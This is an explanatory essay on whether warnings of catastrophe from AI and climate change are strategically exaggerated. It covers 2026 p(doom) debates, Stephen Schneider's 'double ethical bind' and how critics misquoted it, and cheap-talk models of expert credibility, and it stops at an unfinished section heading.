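# Exaggerated warnings of catastrophe and their cost in credibility

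## What counts as exaggerating a risk, and why an advocate might

Critics often accuse people who warn of climate catastrophe, or of human extinction through artificial intelligence (AI), of making the danger sound more likely than they believe it is in order to get others to act. The charge is decades old in climate science. In AI it reached a mass audience in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw his post as either a blunder or "fear marketing" by a company weeks away from a stock-market listing. The complaint came mostly from left-leaning critics of AI, and Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* phrases it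 as "They're just trying to scare us."

Whether the complaint is fair depends on what the speaker believed, and before that on what kind of thing a figure like 10% is.

### Probabilities for something that has never happened

A subjective probability expresses how strongly a person believes something will happen, from 0% (certain it will not) to 100% (certain it will). Someone who gives an event a 10% probability should in principle be willing to pay up to £1 for a ticket worth £10 if the event occurs. AI researchers call their own probability of human extinction, or of a comparable catastrophe, p(doom), though the exact outcome and time period vary by speaker.

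Most of the probabilities people rely on come from counting. A car insurer counts past accidents among similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that extinction by AI has no usable reference class, since animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. Theory can sometimes replace counting. Nobody has watched an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers know how often small ones hit and how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. No comparable model exists for AI, so estimates of the risk rest on judgement.

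Forecasters can earn trust in their judgement through a record of past predictions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made expert predictions checkable by tying each one to an objective measure and a deadline, and then waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, remarks that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that all humans will die. Tetlock now takes part in a project in which AI systems forecast smaller AI disasters as well as extinction, such as one that kills a thousand people. People would survive to observe the smaller disasters and might learn something from them about the larger risks.

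A good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill on rare ones. AI as Normal Technology imagines two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she overstates the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of ten thousand. If they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of the better score under a common scoring rule. By a rough calculation, something like a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough if both were scored on the same events, but that is still far more than anyone could make in a career. A habit of saying 10% is easier to catch. Someone who gave 10% to each of fifty unrelated disasters, none of which happened, would look badly wrong,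 because fifty misses in a row have only about a 0.5% chance if the figure is right. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way, because there is no such series of extinctions to score them against.

### Five things people call exaggeration

A researcher who privately puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 2% but tells a parliamentary committee it is 20% is lying. Strategic exaggeration means stating or implying a higher probability of harm than one believes, in order to move an audience. Writers on large building projects apply the same standard to budgets. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) counts deliberate misstatement of costs and benefits as lying, and adds that political theory classes a lie told for the public good (in this case, taxpayers' money) as a "noble lie". Softer wording makes the case less clear. If the same researcher says only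 that AI "could well" kill everyone, she implies a higher probability than she believes but can deny having done so.

A researcher who says 20% and believes it, when the evidence supports only 2%, is making a sincere overestimate. AI as Normal Technology describes several ways this could happen. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and they then spend their days among colleagues who agree. Some scoring rules set an unlimited penalty for giving 0% to something that happens and almost none for giving 1% to something that doesn't, so an unsure forecaster does well to pick the top of her range. Stating a high p(doom) can also be a way to show commitment, which is closer to strategic exaggeration, although the speaker may believe the number. One campaigner for a pause in AI development wrote that her estimate for the worst outcomes rose from 20–40%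 to about 60%, partly because of events but mainly because she had felt scared and powerless every day.

Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, seems to have had this sort of error in mind when he wrote that Jacob Coxon was "exaggerating what AI is likely to do anytime soon". Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, which Hubinger's post then backed. In the passage Talking Points Memo quotes, Marcus disagrees with Coxon about timing but still considers him a plausible witness to how people at the leading companies think.

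Leaving out caveats is a separate matter, because everything the speaker says may be true. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider coined the term "double ethical bind" for the conflict between stating every caveat and being heard at all. Other people may also drop a speaker's caveats when they repeat a claim. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview and added, as Harford reports, that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Repeating the figure without that caveat makes a guess seem more like a measurement.

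A risk is also exaggerated when a speaker presents the worst case as the expected case, or an audience takes it that way. "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has an ending in which an AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that 2027 was the forecasters' modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster who spreads her probability over several decades might give the most likely year only 15%. The forecasters disclosed the difference, but it could not fit in the title.

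Finally, a speaker can name one outcome or date and be understood to have named another. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade". The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) made the deadline six years earlier, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted his words exactly and then restated them as a claim about 2030. Pinker places the year 2027 directly after the odds of extinction, although the passage he quotes from the scenario dates the killing to 2030. Outcomes are confused too. Axios lists estimates of human extinction beside a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Even an accurately reported figure may be misunderstood. Axios suggests that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty,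 while outsiders take it as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave those odds before takeoff.

Of these speakers, only the one who privately estimates 2% but publicly says 20% is plainly lying. A person can omit a caveat or dwell on a worst case to mislead, but either can also happen because space was short or because someone else retold the claim.

### What would show intent

A critic who alleges strategic exaggeration needs evidence of what the speaker believes. The best evidence would be a private statement, such as an email or a remark to a colleague, that gives a lower figure than the public one. An admission would also work. Private statements can also suggest that a speaker is sincere. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects Coxon's forecast but values his thread for what it revealed about thinking inside Anthropic and OpenAI. If researchers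 there discuss extinction among themselves in the same terms they use in public, it is less likely that the warnings are for show.

Without documents or confessions to show that an advocate exaggerated on purpose, a critic can check whether the advocate's errors all run in one direction, since honest mistakes should run in both. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) makes a well-known argument of this kind about construction. It examines 258 transport projects worth $90 billion, finds that their costs were systematically underestimated, and concludes that error cannot explain the pattern and that lying is the best explanation.

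Optimism bias would also produce these lopsided errors, without anyone lying, because most people judge the future more favourably than experience warrants. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) classes this bias as self-deception and finds the strategic explanation more persuasive where political and organisational pressures are high. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) objects that forecasters would have had to keep fooling themselves despite 70 years of cost data. That objection is reasonable for forecasters who see projects finished and find out what they cost, but it has little force for AI extinction, where forecasters have had no outcomes to learn from.

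Selection is also a problem for the test. If a hundred honest forecasters err at random in both directions and newspapers quote only the five most alarming, the errors in the public record will all overstate the risk.

A failed forecast alone is not evidence of the forecaster's intent. An event with a 10% chance will fail to happen nine times in ten, and even an unqualified prediction that proves wrong may have been sincere. In the introduction to their 2026 reissue, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor, who sharply criticize p(doom) estimates, write that they are not accusing forecasters of intending to mislead, though they think the effect is misleading.

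### The threshold argument

Exaggerating a risk may not help an advocate, because the honest figure may already justify the precaution. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $100. On average it saves $100 times the probability of the loss, so it is worth taking whenever that probability exceeds 1%. At an honest estimate of 10%, the average saving is $10. Claiming 50% raises the apparent saving to $50 but doesn't change the decision. If the audience accepts this reasoning, an advocate who inflates the figure risks exposure and gains nothing.

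Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, asks the reader to grant only a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop a technology that humanity could not be confident of surviving. He argues that this is already enough to warrant urgent research and precautionary measures. The 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, so the implied probability of extinction may be lower still. The campaigner whose own estimate rose with her fear considers a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe more than enough to seek a pause, and thinks that differences above that level generally do not affect what to do. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* makes a similar point about the difference between 2% and 17%.

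The threshold moves, however, with the price of the precaution and its chance of working. One objector to Chappell's post replied that even if the 1% were right, research could do little about a technology that does not yet exist. In general, if a precaution costs *C*, has a chance *r* of working, and would avert a loss *L*, it is worth taking when

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

If the 1-unit precaution has only a one-in-ten chance of working, it is justified when the probability of catastrophe is above 10%, instead of 1%. A precaution that costs 20 units needs a probability above 20%, even if it is sure to work. An advocate who wants more safety research can therefore make the case with an honest estimate, even if that estimate is quite low. One who wants to halt an industry may find that an honest estimate is too low to justify doing so.

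Exaggerating a risk helps an advocate only when the audience would act at a probability between the advocate's real estimate and the stated one. Suppose an advocate believes the risk is 10% but says it is 50%. Listeners who would act at 1% would have acted anyway, and those who need 60% would still not act. The exaggeration can sway only people in between, such as those who would act at 20%, and only if they think the number has some basis. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence, and a 95% chance would presumably get the same response.

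A high threshold may also influence what advocates sincerely believe. The pause campaigner suspects that some people in AI safety have libertarian views that allow state control of a technology only if it is uniquely dangerous, and that their risk estimates have risen towards certainty to meet that standard. Another member of the same forum said this did not match their experience, and that they had more often heard colleagues say that even a 1%, 5% or 10% risk was enough to take very seriously.

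### Attention, money and influence

All of this assumes that people are already listening. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. One of these collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The creators brought their own followers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a dramatic title, but it indicates how few viewers a small organisation can expect if it simply publishes its own videos.

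Forecasts can also make the forecaster famous. Harford describes Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods did not work especially well but who prospered by advertising his successes. Critics suspect that AI companies have more to gain. In Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade thinks doomsday talk tempts the laboratories because it helps them recruit. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Hall et al., 2026) argues that alarm can justify more corporate investment and rules that entrench dominant firms, and distract from present harms such as water depletion and surveillance. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry itself has imposed.

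Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* disputes the idea that AI companies warn of catastrophe for commercial gain. It argues that the warnings would be "a massive failure" as marketing, because they invite hearings and data-centre pauses when the companies need growth to justify their valuations. It says employees who speak out are better placed to gain, through podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups. Both accounts of the incentives are plausible, but neither is evidence that any particular speaker gave a risk estimate they did not believe.

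### Suspected costs

Exaggeration may sometimes work, but critics think it also does harm. The most serious harm would be backfire, where a warning leaves its audience less convinced, less trusting or less willing to act than no warning would have. An exaggerated warning that merely persuades fewer people than a measured one has not backfired in this sense.

Critics most often say that exaggerated warnings damage credibility. A speaker's credibility is how far an audience changes its belief when that speaker makes a claim. If an expert puts a risk at 10%, a listener who moves from 1% to 8% gives the expert a lot of credibility, while one who moves from 1% to 1.5% gives very little. People who did not exaggerate may lose credibility too. The writer Andrew Doyle expects audiences tired of climate alarm to dismiss AI researchers instinctively, and cites an ecologist who predicted that no humans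 would be left on Earth by 2026.

Critics also fear that belief in a risk will come to follow political affiliation. Marcus reports that people apparently on the right attacked Coxon's character after his warning, and that one thread portrayed him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative.

The remaining worry is fatalism. The Irish Times opened its article by asking why anyone should invest in a pension if the forecast is right. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher the paper interviewed, thinks panic over such forecasts increases risk, because frightened people can become paralysed or hand power to those who promise safety.

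## Stephen Schneider's "double ethical bind"

Critics who say that climate scientists exaggerate on purpose have long cited a few sentences by Stephen Schneider as an admission. Schneider, a climate modeller at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado and later at Stanford, gave them to a magazine in 1989. He had set out the idea at greater length a year earlier, in an editorial for *Climatic Change*, the journal he founded and edited.

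### The summer of 1988

In the summer of 1988, heat, drought and forest fires in the United States led reporters, politicians and business groups to press climate scientists with questions about the greenhouse effect. Schneider (1988), in *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, admitted to some pleasure at this. He had long argued that greenhouse gases could bring significant, probably unprecedented change by the middle of the twenty-first century. But he thought the coverage was thin. Television showed dried-up rivers and sweltering cities, then explained the science with a ten-second graphic of coloured arrows, and few stories separated what most researchers accepted from what they considered speculative. The more immediate cause of the drought in May and June was a displaced jet stream that sent storms into Canada. One of his colleagues suspected that unusually cold Pacific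 water had displaced it. Schneider thought people came to believe that global warming had caused the heat mainly because they kept hearing that it had.

Schneider worried that if the next summer turned out cold and wet, scientists might lose the public's interest and "some of our credibility as well". He objected that the coverage claimed too much, even though it favoured his own side of the argument.

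Schneider himself explained a hot summer by comparing the climate to dice with 120 faces, each standing for a kind of weather, such as a warm month or a wet one. Past records show how often each face comes up, and greenhouse gases change some of the cold faces to warm ones. Suppose that 20 faces are hot summers and 20 are cold ones, and that the gases turn ten of the cold faces hot. The chance of a hot summer then rises from one in six to one in four, and the chance of a cold one falls from one in six to one in twelve. A single hot summer proves little, because the old dice would produce one about every six years, and a single cold summer would not refute the warming, because the new dice still produce one about every twelve. Over sixty summers the old dice would give about ten hot ones and the new dice about fifteen, and luck alone could occasionally produce a gap that large.

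Schneider liked the metaphor because it showed people that they would have to wait to be sure. But gases keep accumulating in the meantime, so people then have to adapt to a larger change. He thought that whether to act before the evidence was conclusive was a value judgement, which no experiment could settle.

Schneider used the dice to try to deal with a conflict he named in the same editorial. Scientists are loyal to the scientific method, so they add caveats when they speak in public. Most also want to make the world better, which means promoting their own view of what should be done and, he added, admitting openly what their values are. A twenty-second television spot could reach 50 million Americans but left no time for hedging. He called this the "double ethical bind" and described it as "groping to find the balance between being effective and being honest". He offered no formula for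 resolving it, but said scientists would have to experiment with phrases that the public could follow and that did not do "too much damage" to the complexity of the science. Those who refused to try would leave the job to others, he argued, and would be partly to blame if they disliked the result. Scientists had already spent much time in the 1970s and early 1980s negotiating the proper way to "go public" about environmental threats (Henderson 2014).

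### Nine sentences in *Discover*

The writer Jonathan Schell interviewed Schneider for the October 1989 issue of *Discover*, a popular science magazine. Schneider (1996) reprinted the disputed nine-sentence passage in *APS News*, the newspaper of the American Physical Society.

Schneider said that scientists in effect promise to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but", so they must include all their doubts and caveats. But they are also human beings, he went on, and like most people they want a better world, which in this case meant working to reduce the risk of a disastrous change in climate. To do that, they need broad support and have to capture the public's imagination, which takes "loads of media coverage". In the sentence that made him notorious, he concluded that scientists therefore "have to" offer "scary scenarios", simplify and dramatise what they say, and keep fairly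 quiet about their doubts. He called this the "double ethical bind" and said that no formula could solve it. Each scientist must decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", he said, adding, "I hope that means being both."

In the last sentence of the passage, Schneider hopes that nobody has to give up either effectiveness or honesty. Without that sentence, the passage ends on the word "honest" as one side of a balance. People who balance two things usually give up some of each, so a reader would reasonably conclude that Schneider thought the right balance included some dishonesty. The sentence about the bind matters almost as much, because without it "we have to" sounds like advice rather than a description of one half of a dilemma.

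### How critics changed the quotation

The *Detroit News* removed both sentences when it attacked him in an editorial. ClimateSight, a climate blog, sets the newspaper's version beside the original, which shows two more cuts. The paper dropped the promise to tell the whole truth. It also dropped the sentence about reducing the risk of climate change, so "To do that" directly followed the remark that scientists are human beings. Schneider replied to the newspaper, but the shortened version kept circulating. About twenty years later, the blog's author searched for it and found thousands of copies, all on blogs or in newspaper editorials. Schneider told her by email that it was "a major misquote".

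In *Resources and Population*, an article for *APS News* in March 1996, Julian Simon, an economist who argued that almost every measure of human welfare was improving, considered whether warnings of doom might have helped to produce a better environment. He wrote that he would not criticise a mistaken warning unless the person giving it was wilfully ignorant or dishonest, but that some forecasts were "knowingly exaggerated or false". His only evidence for this charge of strategic exaggeration was a quotation from Schneider. It opened with the words "Scientist should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said, and omitted the last sentence of his statement. Even an accurate quotation would have been weak evidence, because Schneider had not named any forecast that he believed to be false.

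Simon reported the mistake himself. According to the correction in APS News (1996), his notice arrived after the March issue had gone to press. The correction does not explain where the words came from. The editors offered Schneider space in the August/September issue, and he used it to reprint the whole passage with the false words in brackets. He complained that the version Simon now called correct was still out of context, and that he had explained the context to Simon during a television debate in November 1995, months before the article appeared. The two men already disagreed about a bet. Simon had offered to bet that any trend in human welfare would improve, then turned down fifteen environmental trends proposed by Schneider and his Stanford colleague Paul Ehrlich, a biologist whose own forecasts of famine had failed.

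*The Economist* used the passage in 2002 to defend Bjørn Lomborg's book *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, which Schneider had criticised in *Scientific American*. It cut the scientist's duty to tell the whole truth, the double ethical bind and the closing hope, and summed up the rest as advice to balance the truth and "necessary lies". Schneider had talked about leaving out doubts and offering frightening scenarios, but did not mention lies. A few months later, Natasha Loder, a journalist at the magazine who had no part in the article, heard him lecture to scientists. He showed them the passage as an example of how opponents might distort their words. After he died in 2010, she wrote on her personal blog that she regretted what the magazine had published.

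John Q (2005), in *Google and the quote doctors*, traced the cuts in Schneider's quote from one writer to the next. The sociologist Frank Furedi had made the same omissions as Dick Taverne in the Guardian. John Q guessed that Taverne had copied The Economist and that The Economist had copied Lomborg, who at least gave the full text in a footnote. He noted that these critics were doing what they accused Schneider of when they left out the qualifications in their evidence to support a cause they believed in.

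In a 2014 legal brief reproduced by DeSmog, a website critical of climate sceptics, two lawyers, Schnare and Riches, repeated Simon's invented words, quoting Schneider as wanting scientists to "consider stretching the truth". They cited Schneider's 1996 reply, where he had put those words in brackets to show that he never said them.

### What the full text supports

Restoring the missing sentences does not end the argument. John Q printed the whole passage, and his readers still disagreed about it, including some who accepted the science of global warming.

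One defender of Schneider compared two of his sentences. If his statement that "we have to" offer scary scenarios is an instruction, then so is his earlier statement that scientists "must" include all their doubts. Nobody can follow both, so it makes more sense to read him as describing two conflicting pressures. The 1988 editorial supports this reading, since in it he complained about dramatic coverage with little science. In his 1996 reply, he said that he had been expressing disdain for soundbites and had campaigned against the idea that the end justifies the means.

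A forensic scientist was not persuaded, and thought that hoping to be honest was "just not good enough" because in court he has to volunteer the limits of his own results without waiting for cross-examination. He would not have objected if Schneider had said that scientists are tempted to leave out doubts and must resist. The editorial also gives this objection some support. Schneider had published the same phrase about a "balance" between effectiveness and honesty a year before the interview, so it was not a slip of the tongue. He had also asked only that metaphors not do too much damage, which allows some damage.

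Schneider later described the conflict in milder terms. In 1996 he wrote that "being honest" had meant covering all the caveats in depth, and "being effective" had meant presenting all the plausible threats. Under these definitions, both require completeness, and the only obstacle to doing both is limited airtime. But in 1988 he had connected being effective with influencing the public, which he said usually meant offering few caveats. His later definition of being effective is hard to reconcile with this earlier one.

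Leaving out a doubt is more misleading when the doubt is large. Another of John Q's readers, who builds models of the Sun, gave an example from his own work. His papers discuss a disputed new estimate of the Sun's composition with the usual hedges, but he would feel justified in telling a reporter that the estimate was simply wrong, because that was what he had concluded. This would give the reporter roughly the right idea if he were 95% sure, but if he were only 60% sure, it would imply far more confidence than he had. Speaking that way about a danger when only 60% sure would be strategic exaggeration, even without stating a false number. Schneider's sentence about making little mention of doubts covers both cases, and he did not say how large a doubt a scientist could leave out.

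A science journalist in the same discussion thought some overstatement was necessary. He argued that most people assume everything is fine until they hear otherwise, so making a fuss can bring them closer to the truth. This may work on listeners who assume there is no risk and discount what they hear, but those who take the warning at face value will think the risk is larger than the scientist does.

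In the full passage, Schneider suggests that scientists might have to drop caveats to get an audience, though he hopes they won't have to. He doesn't admit to having inflated a risk himself. He assumed that caveats would lose the audience, and experimenters have since tested that assumption.

### Schneider's remedies

Schneider complained that people who quoted him also left out his solutions. One was to use metaphors, like the dice, that convey both urgency and uncertainty. Another was to produce a hierarchy of writings, from editorials to articles to books, so that anyone who had heard the short version could look up the caveats. The hierarchy doesn't help a viewer who sees only the twenty-second spot, so the metaphor in the spot has to convey the uncertainty by itself.

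He also urged scientists to separate the scientific questions of what can happen and how likely it is from the question of what to do about it, and to warn their audiences that the latter is a value choice. When they gave a probability, he wanted them to say whether it was objective or subjective and what it was based on. Scientists can calculate the odds of a hot summer from records of past summers, but they need judgement to estimate the odds that a warming climate will cross some dangerous threshold.

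He followed this advice on Australian television in 2010, in an exchange that the climate scientist Judith Curry reproduces in *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change*. He said that he did not take "10% risks with planetary life support system", and immediately added that this was his personal view and reflected his values, so a listener could accept the 10% and still disagree about what to do.

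Chris Russill, a communication scholar whose paper Curry quotes at length, admired much of this but thought it did not go far enough. The dice explain well why one hot summer proves nothing and why uncertainty is no reason to wait. But they deal only with uncertainty about the next roll, and someone deciding on climate policy also does not know how many faces the gases have repainted. Schneider came to recognise this and turned to subjective probability, but Russill saw a problem with that too. If the odds rest on expert judgement, scientists gain authority over questions that other citizens might expect to judge for themselves. Russill wrote that Schneider knew his approach tended towards elitism and accepted this as a necessary consequence.

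Russill also objected that Schneider taught scientists to adapt to journalists' habits, including some that they should have challenged. He concluded that Schneider's remedies helped scientists cope with difficult circumstances but were not a new way of communicating science. This is a fair description, although help with coping may be what a scientist needs most during an interview.

Curry's own, more basic objection was that the bind arises only for scientists who try to influence the public and policy, not for those who simply discuss their latest findings. The latter do have less reason to hide their doubts, but they get the same twenty seconds on television. She also suspected that the metaphors were meant to win support rather than improve understanding. The dice metaphor fits that suspicion poorly. In the summer of 1988, an advocate who cared only about support would have told viewers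 that the heat was proof of global warming, whereas Schneider used the dice to explain that it was not.

### Schneider's record

Schneider's published work offers another way to test the charge, because someone who exaggerates to serve a cause would probably be reluctant to publish results that make the danger look smaller.

Schneider's career began with a warning about cooling. In *Stephen Schneider*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Ehrlich (2014) recounts that seminars at Columbia University, some by Ichtiaque Rasool, drew him from plasma physics towards climate modelling. In 1971 he and Rasool calculated in *Science* that if people quadrupled the amount of dust and other fine particles in the air, the Earth could cool by as much as 3.5°C. They believed this could trigger an ice age if it lasted several years. Carbon dioxide had a much weaker effect in their model. The press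 took an interest, and Schneider, the most junior member of the team, became its spokesman.

Critics have since cited the paper to suggest that Schneider would warn of any catastrophe available. He was not contradicting a settled view when he wrote it. Naylor (2024), in *Atmospheres of influence*, finds little scientific consensus about climate change in the 1970s, and Peterson (2008) calls the supposed consensus on global cooling a myth. Within a few years Schneider acknowledged in print that he and Rasool had overestimated the cooling from particles and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide. He thereby withdrew the result that had first brought him attention, but this is weak evidence against the critics' charge because he went from warning of one danger to warning of another.

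Schneider's work on nuclear winter is better evidence. In 1983 a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and freeze the interiors of continents. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air. Schneider and his colleague Starley Thompson used a three-dimensional model, in which winds carry heat from the oceans to the land, and found much less severe cooling. In a 1986 article for *Foreign Affairs*, they wrote that the apocalyptic global outcome was now extremely unlikely, though they still expected serious harm, including to food supplies.

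Here he made a frightening scenario less frightening without replacing it with another. He did so in a magazine for policymakers, where an advocate might have been most tempted to leave the larger estimate uncorrected, and three years before the interview that drew criticism of him. One article can't prove that he always mentioned his doubts on television, but a scientist who thought a good cause justified overstating a threat would be unlikely to write it.

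In the 2010 Australian programme, Schneider faced 52 self-described doubters. *Climate Scientist Stephen Schneider Versus The Sceptics* (2014), a case study of the exchange, describes how one accused him of exaggerating and another of scaremongering. He denied exaggerating and went through the evidence for his figures again. He agreed that some scientists overstate the danger but said that others understate it, and he told the audience that "end of the world" and "good for you" were the two least likely outcomes. When the presenter asked near the end whether Schneider had changed any minds, few people raised their hands.

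## What happens when an audience expects exaggeration

The doubters Schneider met on Australian television could not check his figures, and some thought he was inflating them. A listener in that position may reasonably discount a warning even if it is true. Economists study this problem with models of cheap talk, meaning communication that takes no money or effort to send and that listeners cannot verify. Listeners therefore believe it only if the speaker has no reason to mislead them.

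### Why listeners can't rely on exact figures

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extremes. If a speaker and a listener want the same thing, the speaker can reveal everything and the listener can believe it. If one person's gain is always the other's loss, the listener learns nothing useful. Most warnings fall in between. An advocate and the public both want to avoid a disaster, but the advocate may want more precautions than the public would choose. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in such cases the speaker in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

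Suppose the size of a danger could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Listeners want to prepare for its true size, and an expert who knows that size wants them to prepare for 10 points more. If they took her figures at face value, she would say 50 when the true size was 40. Once they learned to subtract 10, she would say 60, and each further correction would lead her to add another 10, without end.

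They can believe her, however, if she says only "below 30" or "above 30". They then prepare for the middle of the range, which is 15 or 65. If she finds a danger of exactly 30, she wants them to prepare for 40, which is halfway between the two, so either message suits her equally. She prefers the lower message below 30 and the higher one above it, so she has no reason to lie. But people now hear the same warning about a danger of 35 as about a danger of 95. If she wanted them to add 25 points or more, even this crude division would fail, because she would always prefer the higher message.

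### An expert who counts everyone's losses

The expert in this example might want extra caution for selfish reasons. *Communication Failure* (Colo and Pommey, 2026) considers an expert who cares only about the public's total welfare, and finds that people may have even less reason to believe her.

Colo and Pommey imagine *n* people who each choose how much to emit. A person who emits *e* gains *e* − *e*²/2, and everyone suffers a loss of φ/2 times the square of total emissions. Only the expert knows φ, the severity of the damage. Each person stops emitting when the benefit of a little more equals the extra harm to themselves, which happens at

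*e* = 1 / (1 + *n*φ),

where φ is the damage they believe in. The expert counts the harm to all *n* people, so she wants each of them to emit only

*e* = 1 / (1 + *n*²φ).

The two amounts are equal if people believe the damage is *n* times its true size, so the expert would like them to believe exactly that.

The following figures are calculated from the paper's equations; Colo and Pommey do not report them. With ten people and φ = 0.1, each person emits 0.50, while the expert wants about 0.09. People would cut their emissions to 0.09 only if they believed that φ was 1. Even when they know the truth, they emit too much because each ignores the harm to the other nine. Falsely believing that φ was 1 would correct for this, so convincing them of it would be a textbook "noble lie".

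Now suppose everyone knows that the damage, φ, is between 0.1 and 0.5. An expert who finds that it is 0.1 wants people to believe it is 1, so she sends whatever message would alarm them most. An expert who finds 0.5 does the same. Since the message is the same in every case, people learn nothing from it and act on what they already believed. If they expected 0.3 on average, each emits 0.25. When the damage is really 0.5, a true warning therefore has no effect, although people would have cut their emissions to 0.17 if they could have trusted the expert. When it is really 0.1, she benefits from their ignorance, because they would have emitted 0.50 if they had known.

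In general, people discount every message if *n* times the mildest possible damage is at least as large as the worst possible damage. With 200 countries, this happens unless the worst case is more than 200 times as bad as the mildest. Colo and Pommey prove that, under fairly weak assumptions about people's prior beliefs, communication fails at an even smaller *n*, once *n* times the mildest damage reaches the average damage people expect. In the example above, three people would be enough for it to fail.

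Colo and Pommey believe that experts tell the truth but "speak into the wind", because the public can see that a well-meaning expert would have a reason to overstate the risk.

### Whether experts can escape the problem

In this model, an expert can gain credibility by admitting that the damage is very uncertain, because a wider range includes cases in which she would want to reassure people. Suppose the mildest possible damage is 0.001 instead of 0.1. An expert who found it would want each of the ten people to emit 0.91. They would emit 0.99 if they believed her, but only 0.29 if they ignored her and assumed the average of the range. Since 0.99 is closer to what she wants, she has a reason to say truthfully that the damage is mild, and people can learn something when she sounds the alarm instead.

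They don't learn much, though. If every value in the range is equally likely, a further calculation from the paper's equations puts the dividing line between reassurance and alarm at about 0.006. People who hear the alarming message then learn only that the damage is not close to zero, and the damage they expect rises by about 1%. Colo and Pommey advise experts to acknowledge uncertainty, but on these numbers doing so would mainly make their reassurances more believable. In the paper's general results, the highest level of damage at which an expert can credibly draw such a line falls as the group grows, so she can say less and less about severe cases.

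They also suggest that experts may do better speaking to a few political decision-makers than to the general public. This makes sense if each decision-maker represents many of the people who would suffer, as a government does. In the model, the people who cause the damage also bear it. If an expert were instead speaking to five company directors who could each endanger billions of outsiders, she would count the outsiders' losses and the directors might not, so she would still have a reason to exaggerate.

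An expert's ability to inform people also depends on whose losses she counts. Colo and Pommey find that when people differ in how exposed they are, an expert who sides with the most exposed half can inform people whenever an expert who cares about everyone equally can, and also in some cases where the impartial expert can't. An expert who sides with the least exposed half does worst of the three.

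An expert who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to mislead anyone. But Colo and Pommey show that if she gives even slight weight to the public's welfare, people can no longer take her exact figures at face value. This result lends some support to Curry's objection that Schneider's bind arises only for scientists who try to influence policy. But the bind is hard to avoid, because few people who study a catastrophe are indifferent to whether it happens.

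These results depend on the audience being unable to check anything. Colo and Pommey think this may have been true of climate science in the late 1980s, when the evidence came from computer models and ancient ice, and scientists expected the warming to become evident only around 2000. People can now observe some of the warming, so it is less true of climate science today, but it is still fairly true of forecasts of extinction by AI.

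Vosooghi and Caparrós (2022), in *Information disclosure and dynamic climate agreements*, model the opposite case. In their model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has verifiable findings and commits in advance to a rule for disclosing them. According to Colo and Pommey, the IPCC then usually does best by revealing everything. Publishing data and methods could therefore improve an expert's credibility more than carefully choosing a tone.

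Cheap-talk models also assume that lying carries no penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places them at one extreme and, at the other, models in which people can withhold information but not lie. Leaving out caveats, as Schneider described, is closer to the second kind. Most scientists probably dislike lying and fear for their reputations, and Colo and Pommey acknowledge that reputation may make experts more believable. Their model also assumes a single expert, or a group that the public sees as speaking with one voice. Theorists have reached mixed conclusions about what happens when several experts speak separately.

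Other models give experts more influence. In Park's (2016) *The Strategic Manipulation of Asymmetric Climate Conflicts*, countries suffer different amounts of damage, and climate scientists can manipulate what decision-makers do. Colo and Pommey propose a test of whether their explanation fits real audiences. If they are right, people should trust equally competent experts less about global problems than about local ones, and even sympathetic listeners should discount warnings about global problems. People who merely reject unwelcome news would have no reason to follow that pattern.

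### Exaggeration and climate treaties

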